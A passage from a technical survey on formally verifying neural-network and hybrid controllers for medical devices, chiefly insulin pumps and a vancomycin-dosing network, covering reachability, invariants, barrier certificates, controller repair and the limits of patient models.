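Separately trained networks rarely give the same output at the point where one takes over from another. Suppose that at the same glucose reading the ordinary network gives 0.8 units and the exercise network gives 0.5. If the set of states lies across the guard between them, the dose jumps by 0.3 units somewhere inside the set. A polynomial cannot approximate a jump closely, so the tool has to split the set at the guard or widen the error interval to cover both doses. Widening the interval adds 15 mg/dL of uncertainty for a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. In an exoskeleton, the jump is itself a hazard, because a sudden change in torque can throw the wearer off balance even if both torques are safe when held steady. The specification should limit both the output and its change at a switch.

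A learned classifier makes the guard hard to compute. For the five-level controller, the tool only had to widen a known threshold by 10 mg/dL. For a classifier, it has to bound each mode's score over the whole set of states and continue with every mode it can't rule out. Loose bounds create branches that no real device would follow.

How often the analysis branches depends on the plant. The racing car passes each junction once, but glucose can stay near a boundary for hours, and each check during that time produces new branches, as in the five-level controller. Either hysteresis or a rule that several decisions in a row must agree reduces the branching, but the proof then has to track the recent decisions as part of the state.

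Merging and handover regions both keep the number of mode sequences manageable. Merging needs no prior knowledge and works when modes change often, as insulin levels do, but each merge loses precision. Handover regions work best when a device stays in each mode long enough for the controller to bring the state back into a small region. The racing car's network had to steer the car out of each segment within an 8-centimetre strip, heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. Biological variation makes such narrow regions implausible for a patient.

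### When the controller has the wrong state

A controller's estimate of the patient's state can be wrong even when its sensors are accurate. An insulin controller, for example, estimates how much of the delivered insulin has yet to act, and no sensor corrects this estimate if the insulin is absorbed more slowly than usual. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies a fixed controller that acts on a wrong estimate of the state.

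Their method works backwards from the end of the period. For a lower glucose limit of 70, it would calculate a value V(x, t) for every state x and time t. This value is the lowest that G − 70 could get between t and the end of the period if all errors were as bad as possible. At the end of the period, V is simply G − 70, and a differential equation gives V at each earlier time. A state is safe if its V is positive, and the size of V is the safety margin. Lin and colleagues also propose using these margins to choose between controller settings.

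For a neural network, finding the worst error exactly is usually too hard. Instead, a network verifier bounds all the outputs the network could give for any estimate within the error limit, and the proof assumes the worst output in that range. If true glucose is 130 and the estimate can be off by 10, the two-unit dosing network with no insulin pending gives between 0.2 and 0.6 units of insulin. The proof would assume 0.6 when checking for low glucose. This is pessimistic but sound, provided the real estimation error never exceeds the assumed limit.

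Working backwards avoids the accumulated error of flowpipes, but solving the equation usually means storing V on a grid of states. With 50 grid points per variable, the three-variable model of a taxiing aircraft in one of the case studies needs 125,000 points. Ten variables would need about 10^17, so the detailed insulin model is too large for this approach. An engineer could apply it to a much simpler patient model, but would then have to justify the simplification.

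### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, the decision that needs to change can come well before the violation. In the example of the unannounced run, forbidding the action just before the violation does nothing, because the mistake was the 2-unit dose much earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a procedure that searches backwards for the decision to change.

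ReachECO computes the reachable set forwards until some part of it can enter a forbidden state. It then looks for a different action at that point. If none helps, it goes back one control step and looks for an action there that allows two safe steps in a row, then goes back again and looks for three. If it finds no way to avoid failure from a state, it adds that state to a "losing set", which the controller must avoid from then on. Repairs for different failures can conflict because they may require different actions in the same state. A solver therefore looks for one controller that satisfies them all and stays close to the original.

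ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use a learned controller built as a circuit of small lookup tables, so a repair can change individual cells without altering the others. An ordinary neural network doesn't have this structure. If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is provably safe in the model for the period examined, and in some cases for unlimited time. Otherwise, ReachECO stops and reports that it found no repair.

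On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers tested, in about 19 seconds on average when given only the states that count as a collision. The repairs changed the action in about 13 per cent of cells. A further comparison tested ReachECO against retraining the same type of controller on its failures until it passed verification. With the exact losing set given to both methods in advance, ReachECO changed the action in 8 per cent of cells and retraining changed it in 97 per cent. For a device that has already been through clinical trials, such small changes would be valuable because most of the trial evidence would still apply to the repaired controller.

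Another controller, which steers a car around an obstacle, had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification could not rule out a collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the original fault may have been a rare real failure or only a product of the over-approximation. An unnecessary repair does little harm in a car, but in an insulin pump it could mean withholding insulin that the patient needed.

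Insulin's delay would make the search much deeper. On the larger version of the cruise-control task, ReachECO had to plan at least 11 steps ahead, which was too many with 11 possible actions per step, so the researchers allowed it only full braking. Insulin takes about 15 control steps to reach its peak action and continues to act long afterwards. Stopping the infusion is the equivalent of full braking. The losing set consists of states in which even that comes too late, such as 120 mg/dL with four units pending. If the specification contained only the lower limit of 70, the repair could satisfy it by withholding insulin far too often. The specification would need an upper limit as well, and some states may then have no dose that satisfies both.

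## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

The reachability proof for the five-level insulin controller covers the 12 hours after one dinner, and four years of wearing a pump contain 2,920 such periods. The proof can't be repeated for each period because it assumes that glucose starts between 120 and 160 mg/dL, and Chen and colleagues could not prove that glucose ends the night even between 70 and 180. The next period may start from a state that the proof does not cover. Extending the flowpipe to four years also fails, because its error keeps growing.

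An invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true, avoids both problems. Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, use a proof rule with three requirements:

1. Every permitted starting state satisfies the invariant.
2. If the invariant holds before a control step, it also holds after the step.
3. Every state that satisfies the invariant is safe.

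By induction, the system is then safe after any number of steps. The proof for each step assumes only that the invariant held at the step before, so approximation error doesn't build up.

"Glucose is at least 70 mg/dL" meets the third requirement but not the second, because a person at 75 with four units of insulin pending will soon drop below 70. An invariant usually has to be stricter than the specification. For the two-unit dosing network, let G be glucose, let p be the pending insulin, and define

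F = G − 50·p

Let G be glucose in mg/dL and p the units of insulin delivered but yet to act. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, F = G − 50·p is the level glucose will reach if the pump gives nothing more. The invariant is F ≥ 70. As pending insulin acts, G falls by 50 for every unit that leaves p, so F stays the same. Food raises F. The network gives insulin only when F is above 110, and never enough to bring it below 110. So if F starts at 70 or above, it never falls below 70, and neither does G, because p is never negative.

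This proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds for any number of years. But it assumes that a unit of insulin always has the same effect and that nothing else lowers glucose.

### An antibiotic controller with a machine-checked proof

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a property that holds for unlimited time for a learned controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much damages the kidneys, and too little fails to cure the infection. Every 12 hours, a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs chooses a dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It was trained on about 2,400 decisions made by a rule-based controller for 50 simulated patients.

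The patient model treats the body as a single compartment of volume V. The drug enters the blood from the gut at rate ka and leaves it at rate ke. A dose D produces this concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

The drug concentration added by a dose peaks at t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke). With an absorption rate ka of 1 per hour, an elimination rate ke of 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres, a dose of 1,000 mg adds a peak of about 15.5 mg/L after about 2.56 hours. The peak is proportional to the dose D, so it equals K·D, where K is about 0.0155 mg/L per milligram.

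In this model, the total concentration is exactly the sum of the concentrations from the separate doses, because elimination is proportional to concentration. Sirman and colleagues call this sum an overestimate, but since it is exact, it adds no safety margin.

If c is the concentration just before a dose, the condition on the network is

c + K·dose ≤ limit

With a limit of 30 mg/L, the network may give up to about 1,290 mg when c is 10, but only 323 mg when c is 25. The proof is by induction. If doses are at least t* apart, the drug from earlier doses is already declining when a new dose is given, so it contributes at most c from then on. The new dose adds at most K·dose, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

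For example, a first dose of 1,000 mg leaves 6.7 mg/L after 12 hours. A second 1,000 mg dose gives a bound of 22.2 mg/L, and the true peak is 20.7 mg/L. If the patient continued with 1,000 mg every 12 hours, the bound would never rise above 25.1 mg/L.

The exponentials in the formula depend on the patient's constants, not on the network. Once an engineer has computed K, the condition is a linear inequality between one of the network's inputs and its output, a form that network verifiers accept.

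Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for ReLU networks, proves this inequality for every permitted combination of the five inputs. Rocq handles the exponentials, the peak and the induction. It is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof someone else has written. The engineer writes the condition once in Vehicle, a specification language, which translates it into queries for Marabou and statements for Rocq. This prevents Marabou from proving a slightly different condition from the one Rocq assumes. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation for Rocq and three other provers.

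The exponentials are usually irrational, so Vehicle works with upper and lower bounds on them, which Rocq then proves. When ka is larger than ke, the specification combines the upper bound on e^(−ke·t*) with the lower bound on e^(−ka·t*), which can only overestimate the peak. When ka is smaller, it uses the opposite bounds. The paper's text swaps these two cases, but the specification file that the tools read is correct.

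Marabou handles strict inequalities poorly, so the specification treats the top 1 per cent of the concentration range separately. In that part of the range, the network must output a dose below a tiny threshold, and the proof treats any such dose as zero. The theorem applies to a real pump only if the pump rounds these doses down to zero.

### Testing the vancomycin theorem

The theorem sets only an upper limit on doses, so a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate their network's clinical performance, because they trained it only to show that a network can meet the condition.

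Rocq accepts Marabou's result without proof, as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the theorem. This is a practical concern because the yearly competition has found such bugs in many network verifiers.

The published Rocq file uses only illustrative constants, setting absorption at 4.5, elimination at 3.5 and the dosing interval at 2, without units. If that interval stands for 12 hours, the drug's half-life is about 1.2 hours, whereas *Recent Advances in the Development of Semisynthetic Glycopeptide Antibiotics* gives 6 to 12 hours for healthy adults. With these constants, less than 1 per cent of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, so the doses hardly accumulate.

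The Rocq argument works for other positive constants, as long as ka and ke differ, but Marabou has to check the network again for each new K. An engineer could save work by checking only the largest K in the patient population. Doses are never negative, so the condition then holds for every smaller K too.

The minimum dosing interval is essential. Suppose a patient with no vancomycin in the blood takes 1,937 mg, the largest permitted dose. Half an hour later the concentration is only 14.8 mg/L because most of the drug is still in the gut, so the condition would allow another 979 mg. The concentration would then peak at 45 mg/L. Ignoring the drug in the gut is the same mistake as ignoring pending insulin. An insulin pump gives new doses long before earlier ones reach their peak action, so the vancomycin argument applies to a pump only if the state includes the pending insulin.

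The theorem also does not correctly account for drug that is already in the blood at the start. Its formulas use the starting concentration to set the first dose but omit it from every later total. If a patient starts at 20 mg/L and receives the largest permitted dose, 646 mg, the formula gives 4.3 mg/L twelve hours later, but the true level is 10.3 mg/L. A second dose based on 4.3 mg/L could bring the patient to almost 34 mg/L. A device that measured the concentration would read 10.3 mg/L and give a smaller dose, but the theorem does not describe that device. The error is easy to fix by adding a term to the total for the original drug as it declines, and the condition on the first dose already leaves room for this term.

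A more basic problem is that the model assumes the patient swallows the drug. The FDA label for oral vancomycin says that it treats certain gut infections and is not effective for other types of infection. For infections of the blood, heart valves, bones or lungs, doctors give vancomycin into a vein (*FDA-Approved Antibacterials and Echinocandins*). *Recent Advances in the Development of Semisynthetic Glycopeptide Antibiotics* attributes the preference for intravenous treatment partly to poor absorption from the gut. Absorption can still be significant in critically ill patients, but Rakočević and Guevarra (2024), in *Systemic Absorption of Oral and Rectal Vancomycin in a Critically Ill Patient*, call it unpredictable, so a fixed ka would describe it badly.

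With the example constants, 1,000 mg infused over one hour produces a peak of 19.0 mg/L instead of 15.5. The proof would be easy to adapt, since the peak is still a constant times the dose and comes at the end of the infusion. But the theorem as stated does not cover the usual treatment for the infections that motivated it.

Finally, Marabou checked the network only for temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Many healthy people have counts below 7,500, so a patient could leave the verified range by recovering. An unlimited-time proof requires every input to stay in range indefinitely. The simplest solution is a line of code that moves any out-of-range value to the nearest limit before the network receives it.

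### Deriving the network's requirement from an existing proof

Sirman and colleagues worked out their condition by hand. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead derive the condition from an existing safety proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about hybrid systems, and its theorem prover KeYmaera X.

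The starting point is a control envelope, a rule that gives all the safe actions in each state instead of choosing one. In a cruise-control example, a car approaches another car that drives at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations if they leave enough room to brake later. If v is the closing speed and B is the strongest braking, the gap must stay larger than v²/(2B). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must stay larger than 10 metres.

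The method starts with a proof, based on an invariant, that the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A tool then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions. A network verifier checks that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state where the invariant holds. If it does, the envelope's safety guarantee also applies to the network. Because these formulas can contain nonlinear terms such as v²/(2B), Teuber and colleagues also wrote a program that splits them into linear queries and rechecks possible counterexamples exactly.

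They applied this to networks with 270 ReLUs that advise pilots how to avoid a collision with an aircraft in level flight. The networks were safe for two of the eight possible previous advisories and unsafe for the other six, each of which had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failure. In one failure, the network reverses its earlier advice to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. In another experiment, an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. A clinical trial that reports average results could miss the same kind of fault.

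VerSAILLE can reuse decades of control theory and handle equations that have no explicit solution, whereas the vancomycin proof requires one. The disadvantage of VerSAILLE, as Daggitt and colleagues point out, is that a person has to join the network proof and the envelope proof on paper. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) continues this line of work with a neural car controller.

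For insulin, an envelope would allow any dose after which stopping the infusion still keeps glucose above 70. The condition F ≥ 70 is a crude version of this, but the detailed patient model has no simple formula for the lowest future glucose.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate expresses an invariant as a single function B of the state. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) require B to be zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. A run that starts safely can then never cross the boundary B = 0.

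Suppose vancomycin is infused continuously at u mg per hour and its concentration c, in mg/L, follows dc/dt = u/50 − 0.1·c, with B = c − 30. At the boundary, where c = 30, dc/dt is u/50 − 3, which is negative if u is below 150. Any controller that infuses less than 150 mg per hour at 30 mg/L is therefore safe forever, whatever it does at lower concentrations.

A suitable B is much harder to find when the state has many variables. Zhao and colleagues train two networks together, one as the controller and the other as the barrier. Training penalizes violations of the three properties at sampled points, and a solver then checks whether the properties hold for all states. For a steering task with two state variables, the controller had five hidden units and the barrier had ten.

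The final check makes the barrier a proof, but it also limits the method. Teuber and colleagues report that related unlimited-time methods had not handled networks with more than about 30 nodes. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses one of the bottlenecks. A ReLU barrier consists of many linear pieces, and the slowest step in an earlier method was listing every way those pieces meet along the boundary.

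### An unlimited-time proof for insulin

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller can keep glucose within a chosen range for all time without patients having to announce meals. The controller is a fixed formula, not a learned network, and the patient model has only three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed action of insulin on glucose. The theorem covers every patient whose parameters lie in stated ranges, and every pattern of meals in which glucose enters the blood no faster than a stated rate.

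The proof holds only if six inequalities do. One concerns the lower glucose limit, where the pump has stopped and the body's tendency to return to its basal glucose must outweigh the insulin still acting. With a basal level of 110 mg/dL, a lower limit of 70 mg/dL and the paper's average parameters, glucose at the limit tends to rise by 1.12 mg/dL per minute before insulin action is counted. The remaining insulin action must therefore be below 0.016 per minute. The controller cannot bring it down at the last moment, so it has to limit insulin much earlier.

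The weakest assumption concerns the two insulin variables, which no sensor measures. A Kalman filter estimates these and glucose, and the proof assumes that no estimate is ever wrong by more than three standard deviations. Normally distributed errors exceed that limit about 0.3 per cent of the time. With a reading every five minutes, the error in the glucose estimate would exceed it about five times a week. Such an event might be rare enough to ignore in a proof that covers 12 hours, but it is almost certain to occur over years of use.

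Missing readings cause a similar difficulty, because an invariant often depends on the controller getting a new measurement at each step. *Self-Triggered Control in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) starts from the largest invariant set for an insulin system and calculates how long suitable doses can keep the state inside it without another reading. A device could use that time as the limit on how long it tolerates a lost sensor signal.

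### Stable modes can make an unstable device

A controller may be stable in each of its modes, meaning that disturbances die out, and still become unstable when it switches between them. *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs* (Tan and Platzer, 2021) gives a standard example with two variables, x and y. We can take x as how far glucose is above its target and y as how far active insulin is above its usual level, though the example's numbers are not physiological.

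| Mode | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| A (rest) | −x/8 − y | 2x − y/8 |
| B (exercise) | −x/8 − 2y | x − y/8 |

Exercise doubles the effect of insulin, so the controller halves its response to high glucose. In either mode alone, x and y oscillate with shrinking amplitude. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, one full oscillation brings x back to 0.57.

Now suppose that exercise starts whenever glucose is at its target and ends whenever insulin is at its usual level:

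| Time | Mode just before | x (glucose) | y (insulin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | A | 0 | 1.23 |
| 2.2 | B | −1.52 | 0 |
| 3.3 | A | 0 | −1.86 |
| 4.4 | B | 2.30 | 0 |

The swing has more than doubled, and it will keep growing. The first switch comes when active insulin is at its peak, as when a patient goes for a run soon after a large bolus.

One remedy is a common invariant, a single condition that every mode preserves. Tan and Platzer prove that a condition is invariant for the switched system exactly when it is invariant for each mode within the region where that mode may run. Their result assumes that the state does not jump at a switch, so an engineer working on an exoskeleton would also have to check that the jump in joint speeds at each footstep preserves the condition. In the two-mode example, x² + y² always shrinks if the device uses mode A only when x and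 y have opposite signs and mode B only when they have the same sign.

A patient's exercise does not follow such a rule, so an insulin controller needs an invariant that holds through a switch at any moment. If exercise raises the effect of each unit from 50 to 75 mg/dL and changes nothing else, G − 75·p ≥ 70 works in both modes, but the controller must give smaller doses. To keep G − 75·p at 110 or above from a starting glucose of 210 mg/dL, it can give only 1.33 units instead of 2, which leaves a resting person at about 143 mg/dL.

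Another remedy is to require a minimum time in each mode. In the example, 2x² + y² decays in proportion to e^(−t/4) in mode A, where t is the time spent in the mode, and x² + 2y² does the same in mode B. At a switch, the new mode's value can be at most twice the old one's, so a stay longer than 4·ln 2, or about 2.77, more than offsets the increase. Tan and Platzer verified a minimum of 3 in KeYmaera X. A pump can enforce such a delay on its own modes, but not on changes the patient causes, such as starting to run.

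The controller can also prepare for a switch by making sure the state lands in the next mode's safe region. The racing car proof used handover regions for this. In *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner*, Meng and Fan (2023) trained a controller that slows a simulated car and adjusts its line before it reaches ice. They estimated the safe regions from simulated runs and another neural network, so their good results are experimental evidence, not proof.

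When no single simple safe set is large enough, several can be combined. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, give conditions under which the controller can switch between such sets without leaving their union or switching infinitely often in a finite time. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses a danger that appears after deployment by keeping the old barrier in the unaffected region, adding a new one around the danger, and imposing extra conditions where the two meet. A manufacturer could then avoid redoing a whole proof after a small change.

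### If the kidneys fail during treatment

The vancomycin theorem assumes one network throughout, but a small change would extend it to controllers that switch modes. The induction uses the network's condition only at the moment of each dose, so a hospital could switch to a different network between doses if both networks satisfied the same condition.

An abrupt change in the patient is harder to handle because the theorem assumes a constant elimination rate. The kidneys remove more than 80 per cent of vancomycin, so a sudden loss of kidney function slows elimination. Suppose a patient with 10 mg/L in the blood takes the permitted 1,290 mg, and the elimination rate immediately drops from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour. The concentration then peaks at about 33 mg/L, above the limit of 30, even though the network met its condition.

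A separate condition for failing kidneys would not prevent this, because the dose came before the change. Every dose given to a patient with healthy kidneys has to be safe even if they fail a minute later. The proof therefore needs a common invariant, and the one-compartment model has a simple one. Let a be the amount of drug still in the gut, divided by the volume V. Absorption moves drug from a to c, and elimination removes it from c, so c + a can never rise between doses. The condition becomes

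c + a + dose/V ≤ limit

This condition holds no matter how badly or when the kidneys fail. It also removes the need for a minimum dosing interval, because it counts the drug not yet absorbed, a. Twelve hours after a dose, a is practically zero, so at 10 mg/L the largest permitted dose falls from 1,290 to 1,000 mg. The condition is still linear, so Marabou could check it, but someone would have to rewrite the Rocq proof for an elimination rate that changes over time.

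### The cost of a proof

The Rocq proof for vancomycin is about 1,200 lines long, even though the patient model has only one compartment and an explicit solution. Daggitt and colleagues also had to prove a fact about the derivative of the maximum of two functions and add it to a mathematical library that lacked it. Later projects can reuse that work, but a nonlinear model with thirteen variables would need a different and probably much longer proof.

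Tan and colleagues point out that the number of conditions in their stability proofs can grow with the square of the number of modes. The twenty-mode insulin pump with an exercise button, for example, has up to 380 possible changes from one mode to another. For several standard kinds of switching, KeYmaera X can find and check the whole stability proof automatically, but a person still has to suggest the invariant for unusual designs.

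The labour of writing such proofs may soon matter less, because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Choosing the right theorem remains a separate task. Rocq accepted a theorem that leaves out the drug already in the patient's blood, because the theorem is true as written.

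## Whether the patient model, the modes and the safety limits are right

A theorem about an insulin pump applies to a person only if the patient model includes everything that person's body can do. Write the model as

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ)

where x is the state, u is the insulin dose and θ is a list of constants that differ from person to person. The model can fail in four ways:

- The constants are wrong for this patient. For example, the proof assumes that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, but in the wearer it lowers glucose by 75.
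- The constants drift with illness, stress or exercise.
- The equations leave out part of the physiology.
- The body or the device enters a mode for which the model has no equations.

Errors in the patient model's parameters are hard to avoid because nobody can measure most of them in daily life. According to Kushner and colleagues, the Dalla Man model has around 40 patient parameters, 27 of them free. Some vary over time, and measuring others requires intrusive tracer studies. Fitting the parameters to a person's glucose and pump records is an ill-posed problem because many different sets of values can reproduce the same record. Those sets can still predict different glucose responses to a dose the person has never taken.

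Drift within one person requires a stronger proof than differences between people, because a proof for every constant θ does not cover a θ that changes. Suppose a fever reduces the effect of a unit of insulin from 50 to 30 mg/dL and the controller has adapted to it. When glucose is 210 mg/dL, the controller gives 3.33 units to bring it down to 110. If the fever breaks before the insulin acts, glucose falls to about 43, even though the same controller would be safe in a person whose value always stayed at 30 or always stayed at 50.

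Roman Hovorka's glucose model separates the uptake of glucose that needs insulin from the uptake that does not. During fasting, only about 13 per cent of glucose turnover depends on insulin, so raising basal insulin by half raises total uptake by about 7 per cent. After a meal, the same change raises it by about 50 per cent. A model that merged the two could fit the fasting data well and be wrong by a factor of seven about the effect of the extra insulin after a meal.

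Many models lack a mode for a loose infusion set. The pump keeps adding to its count of pending insulin, but none of that insulin enters the body. Widening the range of insulin sensitivity by a third or a half doesn't cover this case, because the insulin has no effect.

### What the FDA accepted in 2008

Much of the confidence in insulin models comes from the standing of the UVA/Padova simulator. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that the FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. A research group can therefore go from simulation to a trial in people without an animal study, though the trial in people is still necessary. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, the acceptance covers only certain insulin treatments, such as the artificial pancreas,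 new forms of insulin and glucose sensors.

*Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* points out that simulation can test rare and dangerous events, such as large calibration errors or lost sensor data, that researchers could not ethically inflict on volunteers. *Diabetes Technology* recommends simulation for testing extremes and discarding bad designs, but warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. Some researchers also want an animal study because, as *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues, no set of simulated scenarios can include every disturbance a real device will meet.

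The 2008 version of the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, and its developers corrected this in 2013. A 2009 proof that a controller never let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL in this model would have been valid for the model but too optimistic about the risk of hypoglycaemia in real patients.

The 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator kept insulin sensitivity constant throughout the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added daily variation, but a commercial version described in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* still leaves it out. The simulator also does not model physical activity.

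### Three hundred virtual patients are a sample

The full simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the developers sampled the virtual patients' parameters from distributions describing people with type 1 diabetes. The virtual patients resemble the varied patients of a clinic, but random sampling doesn't show how extreme patients' parameters can be. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* counts 36 physiological parameters per virtual patient. Even if each could only be low or high, there would be about 69 billion combinations.

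If a controller keeps all 100 virtual adults safe in some scenario, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate among adults from the same distribution is about 3 per cent. The commercial version has only 11 adults, which raises the bound to about 24 per cent. Both figures hold only if the distribution and the equations are right.

A comparison with real people suggests that patient models are often wrong. In *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) matched 394 people with type 1 diabetes to a different virtual population of 99 patients. For each person, they picked the virtual patient that best fitted two weeks of records, then simulated the remaining days in five-hour stretches. They also tried fitting the model's three insulin-sensitivity constants to each person.

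| | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 74.4% | 3.0% |
| Closest of 99 virtual patients | 64.7% | 6.0% |
| Three constants fitted to each person | 71.9% | 7.1% |

Fitting the constants brought time in range much closer to reality but moved time below 70 slightly further from it, so wrong insulin sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. The equations may be missing something, or the meal records may be wrong.

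### How wide a range a proof can cover

A verifier can replace the sample of virtual patients with a range for every parameter and prove safety for the whole range. Singh and colleagues prove their unlimited-time theorem for insulin this way. The ranges can't be too wide, though, because a dose that is barely enough for one person is dangerous for another.

Suppose one unit lowers glucose by at least s_low and at most s_high. Glucose starts at G, above 180 mg/dL, with no insulin pending and no food on the way. A single dose d has to bring every patient in the range down to 180 or less without taking anyone below 70:

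G − s_low·d ≤ 180 and G − s_high·d ≥ 70

Such a dose exists only if

s_high / s_low ≤ (G − 70) / (G − 180)

| Starting glucose | Largest ratio of s_high to s_low |
|---|---|
| 210 mg/dL | 4.7 |
| 250 mg/dL | 2.6 |
| 300 mg/dL | 1.9 |
| 400 mg/dL | 1.5 |

Clinicians often estimate how much one unit of insulin will lower a person's glucose by dividing 1,700 by their total daily insulin. The estimate is 85 mg/dL for someone who takes 20 units a day and 24 mg/dL for someone who takes 70. A single dose can suit both people when their glucose is 210 mg/dL, but not when it is 250.

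Setting the pump for each person removes most of the difference between people, but not the variation within each person. If a fever can reduce the effect of a unit of insulin to 30 mg/dL and a run can raise it to 75 mg/dL, a ratio of 2.5, then no single dose given at 300 mg/dL is safe and sufficient in both conditions. A real controller can solve this by giving a small dose, measuring the response and giving more later, but only if the specification allows glucose to stay high for some hours.

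Engineers can also narrow the range by covering most behaviour instead of all of it. Kushner and colleagues describe linear models, fitted to one person's records, that each predict an interval containing future glucose 99 per cent of the time. With five such models, the true value lies in all five intervals at least 95 per cent of the time, because each interval misses it 1 per cent of the time and the misses add up to at most 5 per cent. The overlap is narrower than any single interval. But a pump that makes a prediction every five minutes makes 288 a day, and at a 5 per cent error rate the true value would fall outside the overlap about 14 times a day. The models also leave out meals and exercise.

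Bounds on meals and exercise can be learned too. Kushner and colleagues report that Paoletti's group learned sets of likely meal and exercise patterns from past behaviour and designed a controller for the worst case within them. Virtual patients' glucose was in range around 93 per cent of the time without meal announcements. These sets describe a person's habits, so unusual events such as a wedding or a stomach bug may fall outside them.

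### When the device and the body are in different modes

Even with perfect constants, a proof can fail because the device's mode doesn't match the body's, as in the familiar case of an unannounced meal. Kushner and colleagues describe a 72-hour hotel study in which six adults and four adolescents used a controller designed to anticipate meals. Their glucose averaged 140.6 mg/dL in the four hours after announced meals and 197.8 mg/dL after unannounced ones.

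The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. Suppose a user announces 60 grams of carbohydrate, the pump gives one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, and the user then doesn't eat. Six units would lower glucose by 300 mg/dL in a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. If the basal rate is one unit an hour, stopping it for four hours withholds four units. The other two units would still lower glucose from 150 to 50 mg/dL, even if withholding the basal insulin took full effect in time. No controller that gives the whole bolus on announcement can pass verification against this behaviour. The proof has to assume that users eat what they announce, and the manufacturer has to tell users that they must.

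Users' reports are not reliable enough to treat that assumption lightly. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues compared 44,133 meals reported by participants with bolus records and the output of a meal-detection algorithm, and their corrected record contained 51,497 meals. Only 11,205 of the original reports, about a quarter, kept the same size and time. Some of the corrections may be wrong, since an algorithm made many of them, but the discrepancy is still large enough to matter.

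Two mismatches can also interact. People often eat a snack before exercise to prevent hypoglycaemia, and an automatic meal detector may respond to the rise in glucose by triggering a dose of insulin just before they start. Kushner and colleagues therefore advise switching meal detection off before exercise, which requires the user to announce it.

In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) tried to detect missed announcements from glucose and insulin together. Their group at Arizona State University used records from an earlier trial of automated insulin delivery under stress. Of the 14 people enrolled, 12 completed the stress sessions, and only five had enough usable snack data. These five ate a total of 55 snacks without a bolus, between 7 and 18 each.

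For each snack, the researchers labelled the period from 30 minutes before it to two hours after it as a missed meal, and the next two and a half hours as no meal. They turned stretches of data into greyscale images in which each pixel relates glucose at one moment to insulin at another, using a formula for insulin sensitivity. A separate image-recognition network for each person then classified the images. Accuracy ranged from 60 to 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, since the two classes were the same size.

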